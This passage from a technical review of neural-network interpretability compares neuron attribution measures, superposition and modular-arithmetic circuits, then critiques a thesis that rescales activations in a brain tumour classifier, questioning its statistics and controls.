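The fourth measure is the change in the output when one ablates the neuron. An example shows how much the four measures can differ. Two neurons, p and q, feed a third, whose output is ReLU(p − q − 1). For the input being explained, p = 6 and q = 2, so the output is 3. Both p and q are 0 at the baseline and rise in proportion to α.

| Measure | p | q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
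| Activation | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Activation × gradient | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Conductance | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Drop in output when set to zero | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The activation of q does not show that q lowers the output. Activation times gradient has the right sign but ignores the threshold, which keeps the first quarter of the path from affecting the output. Conductance counts only the remaining three quarters, and its scores add up to 3, the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. Conductance scores add up to this difference in every hidden layer, which is the method's main mathematical advantage. Each ablation score measures the effect of removing one neuron while keeping the other, so the scores need not add up to any particular value.

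Methods for scoring a neuron's importance mostly agree in the last hidden layer, because the output scores are weighted sums of that layer's activations. Activation times gradient, conductance and zero ablation all equal the neuron's contribution to the score, provided the neuron has zero activation at the baseline. The choice between them therefore matters mainly for earlier layers.

Activation times gradient is also subject to what Dhamdhere and colleagues call saturation. If the output rises with a neuron up to a limit and then stays flat, the gradient beyond the limit is zero, and so is the score, even though the output depends on the neuron. Conductance includes the part of the path where the output was still rising. The paper's formula for this case mistakenly takes the larger of two values instead of the smaller. Its example of a score that is too high is also wrong as printed, because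 it places the neuron just below a threshold, where the gradient is zero. The example works if the neuron is just above the threshold. With an activation of 1.1 and a threshold of 1, the output is 0.1, but activation times gradient gives 1.1.

The experiments used two convolutional networks, one that recognises objects in photographs and one that classifies reviews as positive or not. Their units are filters, groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. The researchers correlated each score with the effect of ablation on 100 inputs per network. They also trained simple classifiers on the photograph network's highest-scoring filters to distinguish five kinds of object at a time, and averaged the accuracy over four such tasks.

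| Measure | Correlation with ablation, photographs | Correlation with ablation, reviews | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Activation alone did badly on every test. The ranking of the other two scores depends on the test, and neither test is neutral. Ablating filters one by one is close to measuring a gradient, so it favours activation times gradient, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge. If ablation misses a filter's importance because of redundancy, a score that agrees with ablation will miss it too. The classifier test shows that a filter carries information about the object, but the network may not use that information.

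A more direct check was to remove filters until the photograph network changed its answer. When the filters with the highest conductance were removed first, the answer changed after 3.7 removals on average and after 16 at most, out of 5,484 filters. Internal influence, an earlier score that averages the gradient along the path and leaves out the change in activation, did much worse. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 images.

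### Contributions in groups

Scoring each neuron still produces hundreds of numbers per decision. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly contribute together. Their method, CODEC, resembles Sanger's contribution analysis from 1989 but uses newer tools to calculate the contributions and find the groups. Its formula for a hidden neuron's contribution is the same as the formula for conductance, although the paper credits a 2019 study of the retina.

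For the second step, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rebuild each list of contributions from a few recurring patterns. They call these patterns modes. The main test used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. For comparison, the researchers searched for modes in the activations.

They picked the mode that best matched a class, removed the channels (the equivalent of filters) with the largest weights in that mode, and measured how accuracy changed for that class and for others. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the black widow spider, greatly reduced recognition of the spider and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all classes, modes found in contributions were more reliable for identifying the necessary channels than modes found in activations.

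That comparison partly favours contributions by design. They are calculated from the output, so removing channels with large contributions would be expected to change it. The paper calls contributions a direct causal measure, but calculating them changes the input, not the neuron. The calculation follows a path of progressively brighter images, most of which are unlike anything in the training data. The ablations are stronger evidence, and they agree with the contributions.

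The paper also applied CODEC to a vision transformer, which contains fully connected parts with 3,072 hidden neurons each. Removing all the hidden neurons in one part usually lowered performance by only about 10%, since other connections carry information around it. In the later layers, modes based on contributions were again better guides to which neurons to remove than modes based on activations. At the very end of the network, both kinds lost most of their effect, although they still matched the classes well. Elsewhere in the transformer's deeper half, removing the channels most active for a class harmed other classes more than the class itself, so a close match between activation and class was a misleading guide to what the network was using.

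### Recovering a known structure

Ablation can reveal a network's structure if that structure is simple. In *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) generated data from three separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, and trained a single fully connected network on all the data. A good explanation of the trained network should show three parts that correspond to the original networks.

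The researchers replaced each input with its average and measured how much each hidden neuron's activation changed. Then they replaced each hidden neuron's activation with its average and measured how much each output changed. These measurements gave every hidden neuron a list of effects, which the researchers approximated as a mixture of three typical lists. Each typical list mainly connected the inputs of one original network with that network's outputs, so the method had found the right division into the original networks, even across layers.

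The conditions favoured the method. The researchers set it to find three parts, and they trained the network with a penalty that removes small weights, so the remaining connections may already have shown much of the division. The effects also have no sign, so the result identifies which inputs a group of neurons uses for which outputs, but not whether a higher input raises or lowers the output.

### Properties that take up unequal space

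Most studies of activation records assume that a network relies most on whatever causes the largest differences between its activations. Lampinen and colleagues tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained several kinds of network to report independent properties of each input, some simple and others that required combining several input values. The networks had to report every property, so each was equally important to the task.

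The networks learned simple and complex properties equally well, but the simple ones were represented much more strongly in the activations. This can mislead anyone who judges a property's importance by its share of the variance. Suppose one neuron switches between 0 and 6 depending on a simple property and has an outgoing weight of 1. Another switches between 0 and 2 depending on a complex property and has an outgoing weight of 3. Each changes the output by 6. But if each is on half the time, the first accounts for 90% of the variance in the activations, so a principal component analysis would make the complex property look minor.

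A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), discusses the causes. A network usually learns simple properties first, and whatever it learns first tends to dominate its representations. Training the network on the complex property beforehand narrows the gap, but the order of learning does not fully explain it. Another possible reason is that a network can represent a complex property in several ways that are not equivalent, while the natural ways of representing a simple one are all alike. A property's frequency in the data and its position in a sequence also affect how strongly the network represents it. The tasks were artificial, but *Representation biases* cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

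This problem affects methods that use the size of activations more than it affects the records themselves. In the example, multiplying the activations by the outgoing weights gives 6 for both neurons. Bullinaria's analysis of spelling, described earlier, succeeded for the same reason.

### More features than neurons

Labeling each neuron with one concept works only if the network stores one feature per neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower middle layer and then reconstruct the list. Because they chose the features, they could see exactly how the networks stored each one.

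In the paper's introductory example, each network had five input features and a middle layer that held only two values. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The researchers call this superposition. In versions with ReLU neurons in the middle layer, rare features led to neurons that each responded to several features.

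A network can store two features, x₁ and x₂, in one middle value. Let that value be h = x₁ − x₂, without a ReLU, and let the two outputs be ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. The outputs are also correct if only x₂ is present. If both features are 0.8, h is 0 and both outputs are wrongly 0. If each feature is present in 5% of cases, independently of the other, they occur together in only one case in 400, so this error is rare.

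An activation record of such a network is complete but hard to interpret one neuron at a time, because each feature is spread over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features. Sparse autoencoders, like the one in CODEC, are meant to separate the features by searching for more patterns than there are neurons.

The toy networks show that superposition can happen and when it is worthwhile, but not that it causes every neuron that responds to unrelated things. In 2023, Lecomte and colleagues found that small networks can develop such neurons by chance, because of their random starting weights, even with enough neurons for every feature. Finding one in a trained network therefore doesn't prove that the network had too few neurons for its features.

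### Many explanations of one network

Even a perfect test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained fully connected networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They tried both common strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and then worked out what the circuit's neurons compute. In the second, they started with a possible algorithm and looked for activations that behave like its intermediate steps.

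Neither strategy gave a unique result. With the first, 85 different circuits in one network trained on exclusive-or reproduced the answers without error, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. With the second, more than one algorithm fitted the network, and the same algorithm fitted different parts of it.

How serious this is depends on how much the explanations differ. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, h₂ is positive only when both inputs are 1. One can call it "both" and treat a positive value as true, or call it "not both" and treat zero as true. The two descriptions make the same predictions. Two proposed circuits that use different neurons imply different results from removing those neurons, so further ablations could decide between them.

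Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so an explanation can easily reproduce its answers. A task with more inputs would rule out more candidate explanations, but a larger network would also supply more of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. They think stricter criteria may be needed for somebody who wants the one true reason for a decision. The candidate explanations differ in how they describe the network in terms of circuits and gates, but the recorded arithmetic is the same under all of them.

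### A network explained by a formula

At least one kind of fully connected network has a complete and short explanation. In *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (2023), Gromov trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 97, 50 + 60 gives 13. The network then has 97 inputs for the first number, n, 97 for the second, m, and one output for each possible answer, q. One input in each group is on at a time. The hidden neurons have no biases and square their input instead of applying ReLU.

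Gromov found a formula for weights that solve the task. For a hidden neuron with a frequency ω, which is a multiple of 2π/97, and two constants a and b, they are

- from the first number: cos(ωn + a)
- from the second number: cos(ωm + b)
- to the answer: cos(ωq + a + b)

The neuron's pre-activation is the sum of the first two. Squaring it produces several terms, one of which, cos(ω(n + m) + a + b), depends on n and m only through their sum. Multiplying this term by the outgoing weight produces ½cos(ω(n + m − q)), which contains neither a nor b. All the other terms still contain a or b, and they largely cancel out in a layer with many neurons and varied constants.

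The remaining terms, ½cos(ω(n + m − q)) for each of the 48 different frequencies, add up to 24 for the correct q and −0.25 for each of the other 96 values. The formula thus explains why the network is right and never close to choosing a wrong answer.

Gromov then compared the formula with networks trained in the ordinary way. Their weights followed the same wave-like pattern, and the constant in each neuron's outgoing weights was close to the sum of its other two constants, as the formula requires. A record of each neuron's strongest inputs would have been much less helpful, because it would have listed pairs of numbers with nothing obvious in common.

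Several conditions made this possible. The task has an exact mathematical definition, and mathematicians already knew that waves are a natural way to describe remainders. The square function produces the required term exactly, while ReLU would only approximate it. With one hidden layer, each neuron's whole effect is visible in three sets of weights. There are only 9,409 possible input pairs, so one can check the explanation on all of them. The clothing classifier's weights are also available, but it meets none of the other conditions. For example, nobody has a formula for deciding whether a picture shows a coat.

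Later work suggests that the explanation extends somewhat beyond Gromov's design. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that fully connected networks and transformers trained on the same kind of addition all use versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows down the answer. If they are right, some solutions to this task that look different share a method that one can recognise only by looking at groups of neurons together.

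## A documented case: a brain tumour classifier

Recognising a tumour in a brain scan has no known formula to compare a network with, unlike Gromov's modular addition. Mammadova's master's thesis, submitted to ADA University in April 2025, therefore studies a problem closer to the one most people face when they try to explain a trained network. Mammadova recorded the activations of every layer of a fully connected brain tumour classifier and saved all its weights and biases, then altered the activations to see whether the network's answers would improve.

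### The network and the scans

The dataset contains 3,264 MRI images in four classes. Gliomas grow into the surrounding brain tissue and often have blurred edges. Meningiomas grow in the membranes around the brain and usually have clear edges. Pituitary tumours grow in a small gland at the base of the brain. The fourth class contains scans without a tumour. Saeedi, Rezayi and colleagues (2023), in *MRI-based brain tumor detection using convolutional deep learning methods*, apparently used the same collection and counted 926 images of gliomas, 937 of meningiomas, 901 of pituitary tumours and 500 of healthy brains. A network that classified every image as a meningioma would therefore be right for 28.7% of them.

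Mammadova's network has six hidden layers of ReLU neurons. It trained on 90% of the images for 40 epochs (passes through the training images) and classified 82.1% of them correctly. On the remaining 10%, it classified 79.8% correctly (261 of 327). It mainly confused gliomas with meningiomas.

Other methods have scored higher on these scans. Saeedi and colleagues report 96% accuracy for a convolutional network and 86% for a method that looks up the most similar training images. Their multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) reached only 28%, about the same as always answering "meningioma". These figures are not strictly comparable with those in the thesis. The 96% is accuracy on the training images, and the researchers added rotated and flipped copies of every scan before they separated training from test images, so versions of one scan may be in both sets. Mammadova's aim was to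 understand the network rather than to achieve the highest accuracy.

### What the heatmaps showed

Mammadova drew the activations of each layer as a heatmap, with brighter colours for more active neurons. For correctly classified gliomas, the first three hidden layers were mostly dark, the later ones were brighter, and the output layer had a clear peak at "glioma". The other three classes looked much the same apart from the position of the final peak. The patterns had no visible link to the anatomy in the scans, and the heatmaps of right and wrong answers did not always differ clearly. Mammadova concludes that tracking activations was "informative but only to a limited extent" and that doctors would find the results hard to use.

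It is unsurprising that the heatmaps show no link to anatomy, because every neuron in the first layer receives every pixel and the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Neighbouring spots in a heatmap therefore need not correspond to neighbouring parts of the brain. The increase in brightness from early to late layers is also hard to interpret, because a neuron's scale can change without affecting the output.

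Mammadova partly blames the conversion of each scan into a single list of numbers, which discards the arrangement of the pixels. But each saved first-layer weight still belongs to a known pixel, so one could arrange the weights of a first-layer neuron, or the local linear map for a particular scan, as an image and compare it with the scan. Mammadova saved the weights for further analysis but reports no results from them.

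Such pictures might have shown whether the network used the tumour at all, which is uncertain for these scans. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) studied a larger collection that appears to include most of the same images. Attribution methods placed about 28% of the evidence for a prediction outside the brain. A simple classifier given only file information, such as file size and image dimensions, distinguished scans with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 95.9%. The healthy scans in that collection came from a different source from most of the others. A network doesn't receive the file information, but the source may also leave traces in the pixels.

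Mammadova also compared the heatmaps of three networks with the same architecture for one image of a meningioma.

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Heatmap | Mammadova's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 40 epochs | about 80% | few active neurons in the first layer, more in the next two | focus on the important features |
| Overfitted | 100 epochs on part of the data | about 35% | one or two extremely bright neurons in the early layers | memorised details |
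| Underfitted | 3 epochs | below 30% | many active neurons in every layer | no selection of features |

Mammadova interprets a mostly dark first layer as focus in the main network and as memorisation in the overfitted one. Both interpretations may be right, but Mammadova already knew how accurate each network was, and the heatmap alone is not enough to tell focus from memorisation. In a fairer test, people would sort heatmaps from many such networks without knowing which network produced each one. The colour scale could also explain part of the contrast. If Mammadova scaled each heatmap to its brightest neuron, a single extreme activation would make all the other neurons look dark.

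### Rescaling faint activations

Mammadova noticed that when the network was wrong, the correct class often had the second-highest output. She inferred that many errors were close to being right and that a small change to the activations might correct them without retraining. The thesis doesn't report how often the correct class came second, which would happen in a third of errors if the three remaining classes were ranked at random.

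In each layer, the method finds the highest activation and divides the neurons into those above 10% of that value and those below it. It multiplies the activations in each group by that group's factor and passes the results to the next layer. If a layer's activations are 10, 3, 0.8 and 0, the threshold is 1. With factors of 1 for the stronger group and 0.44 for the weaker one, the next layer receives 10, 3, 0.352 and 0.

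Mammadova chose the factors by trying 100 combinations on images that the network had misclassified, pairing ten values from 1 to 5 for the stronger neurons with ten from 0 to 1 for the fainter ones. The best combination, 1 and 0.44, corrected 90% of those images. Mammadova then applied the method to the whole test set and to two networks with shorter training.

| | Main network | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
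|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 79% | 59.99% | 73.57% |
| Accuracy after | 82% | 74.36% | 78.15% |
| Gain (percentage points) | 3 | 14.37 | 4.58 |

Mammadova takes the gains as evidence that the network had detected the right features but given them too little weight, and that boosting faint activations gave those features more influence. If so, rescaling would also help to explain errors, because the activations that need boosting would show which features the network had underweighted.

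### Problems with the explanation

Mammadova describes the code without printing it, so the following objections rest on a reading of the published figures. The most basic is that multiplying an activation by 0.44 makes it smaller, which is not "boosting". The search never tried a factor above 1, so it could not have found one that boosts faint activations. No factor can bring out the many neurons that were completely off, since zero times any number is zero. If the gains are real, they came from weakening the faint neurons, a milder form of ablation, while the explanation requires strengthening them.

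The published loss also casts doubt on the idea that the errors were nearly right. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. A network that gave each of the four classes 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Mammadova's network had a test loss of 2.30, although it was right four times out of five. When it was right, the correct class had the highest of the four probabilities, so p was at least 25% and the loss was at most 1.39. The wrong answers must therefore have had an average loss of at least 5.9, which corresponds to a typical p of 0.3% or less.

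Some errors may still have been close, and the correct class can rank second with a probability of 0.3%. The calculation would also be wrong if the reported loss included a penalty for large weights, but Mammadova mentions none. A smaller network in the same thesis had nearly the same accuracy, 78.9%, with a loss of only 0.63.

### The 90% correction rate

The 90% comes from the images that Mammadova used to choose the factors, so it shows how well the best of 100 combinations fitted those images. All of these images were misclassified to begin with, so a combination would have scored no lower in the search even if it made the classifier misclassify every image it had previously classified correctly.

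It is unclear whether these images came from the training set or the test set. In the description of the method, they come from the training set, but in the results, the misclassified images that Mammadova isolated and analysed come from the test set. If the factors were chosen using test images, the gain from 79% to 82% was not measured on new data.

In that case, the figures also imply that rescaling made many correct answers wrong. A test set of 327 images with 66 errors would gain 59 correct answers if rescaling fixed 90% of them. But accuracy rose by only 3 points, or about 10 images, so about 49 of the 261 answers that had been right must have become wrong. That is nearly one in five, yet Mammadova describes the method as low-risk and says it preserves correct predictions.

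Whether a gain of 10 images could be due to chance depends on how many answers changed in total. If 10 became right and none became wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 59 became right and 49 became wrong, tossing a coin for each of the 108 changes would often produce a difference at least as large. The thesis does not report how many answers changed in each direction. The gain of the 10-epoch network, about 47 images, is too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

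Other counts are also inconsistent. Mammadova reports examining 215 misclassified test images, but a test set of 327 images, a tenth of the dataset, would contain only 66 at 79.8% accuracy. For 215 errors at that accuracy, the test set would need about 1,065 images. The 215 may instead come from a different network, because 215 errors among 327 images would mean an accuracy of 34%, close to that of the overfitted network. None of the four accuracies for the networks with shorter training corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 327, so they may come from a different test set.

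### A comparison in which nothing beat the original network

Because the 10% threshold came from looking at heatmaps, Mammadova also tried two statistical ways to set it. One uses L-moments, which are measures of centre and spread that are less sensitive to extreme values than the usual ones, to place one threshold below the layer's average activation and one above it. The other fits two bell curves to the activations and puts the threshold where they cross. She also used a method called random as a control and one called custom, which appears to be the original 10% rule, though she elsewhere describes it as based on percentiles.

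Mammadova tested each method on 100 images with 24 combinations of factors. The unmodified network classified 87 of the images correctly, and no method did better with any combination. Mammadova presents accuracies of up to 87% as a sign that the custom method is robust, but the unmodified network is just as accurate.

The setting nearest to the one chosen earlier used factors of 1 for the stronger neurons and 0.5 for the fainter ones. With it, the custom method reached 82% accuracy, the bell curves 51% and L-moments 43%. If the custom method is the 10% rule, nearly the same change that had raised accuracy by 3 points now lowered it by 5. With only 100 images, the drop could be partly due to chance, but it doesn't support the earlier gain.

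The random control has a different problem, which is that it appears to have put every neuron in the less active group and so multiplied all activations by the same number. If it had divided the neurons into two random groups, its results would depend on both factors. In the published table, they depend only on the factor for the less active neurons. With a factor of 1.5 for that group, for example, the control scored 86% in all five rows, whether the factor for the other group was 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. The custom method also multiplies all activations by the same number when its two factors are equal, and its results in those cases match the control's.

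| Factor | Random control, whatever the other factor | Custom method, both factors equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 87% | 87% |

The arithmetic of ReLU networks explains these numbers. In a network without biases, doubling the activations at each of the six hidden layers makes all four output scores 64 times as large, so the highest score stays the highest. Biases don't grow with the signal, so they have less influence, which changes few answers. With a factor of 0.5, the signal from the image shrinks to 1/64 while the output biases stay the same size, and many answers change. With a factor of 0, only the output biases are left, so the network gives the same answer for every image. The control then scored 26%, presumably the share of one class among the 100 images.

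Mammadova interprets the control's high scores as a possible sign of redundancy in the network, because changing random neurons did so little harm. If the control scaled all neurons alike, the scores are not evidence of redundancy, and the thesis has no random comparison for any of its methods.

### Controls that would settle the matter

A separate tuning set would remove the doubt about the 90% figure. This would mean dividing the scans into three parts, training the network on the first, choosing the factors on the second and measuring the accuracy once on the third. The tuning set should include images that the network already classifies correctly, so that the choice of factors takes into account new errors as well as corrections.

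The three parts should also contain different patients, which is difficult with this collection. Vangala and colleagues examined the official division of what appears to be the same dataset. Of its 394 test images, 259 were exact or near copies of training images, including 88 exact copies. Mammadova divided the images differently, so these rates do not apply to that division, but randomly dividing a collection with so many copies will put some copies of the same image in different parts.

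The effect on accuracy is less certain. In the larger collection, removing the copies from the test set hardly changed the scores of nine kinds of network. Different scans of the same patient may matter more. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used a related collection of 3,064 scans with patient numbers. The balanced accuracy of four networks was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when scans of one patient could be in both the training and the test set. These differences are as large as the gain Mammadova reports for the main network.

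Some of the labels may be wrong too. Vangala and colleagues report that the creator of the larger collection replaced this dataset's glioma images in his test set because their labels were unreliable. Mammadova's network mostly confused gliomas with meningiomas, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct. Changing the network to match the wrong labels would have made it worse.

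Each result in the thesis seems to come from a single training run, so repeated runs would show whether the gains depend on one particular network. Mammadova also tested smaller networks with some connections missing. The version with 75% of the connections reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for the fully connected one. The thesis attributes the difference to sparsity, but it amounts to 13 images out of 327, and such differences can disappear in new runs. In Li and Oluwadare's original runs, one of two networks was better when patients overlapped and the other when they did not, but this reversal did not recur when the researchers changed the random numbers used for the split or the training. Repetition is especially important for the 10-epoch network, because accuracy can change a lot from one epoch to the next early in training.

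A true random control would choose active neurons at random in each layer, as many as the 10% rule weakens there, and multiply them by 0.44. It would repeat this with many random choices. Neurons that are off should not count, since multiplying them changes nothing. If random choices improved accuracy as much as the rule did, the distinction between strong and faint activations would not matter.

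The last control leaves the hidden neurons unchanged and adds a constant to each class's score. An undertrained network may choose one class too often, and these constants can correct that. Weakening faint activations in six layers might have a similar effect, because it changes the balance between the signal and the biases. One would choose the constants on the same tuning set as the factors. Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, would not be enough, because dividing all scores by the same number changes the probabilities but never the order of the classes. If a few constants gave the 10-epoch network most of its 14 points, the most likely explanation would be an imbalance between the classes, and there would be no need to suppose that the faint neurons had detected anything the network had missed.
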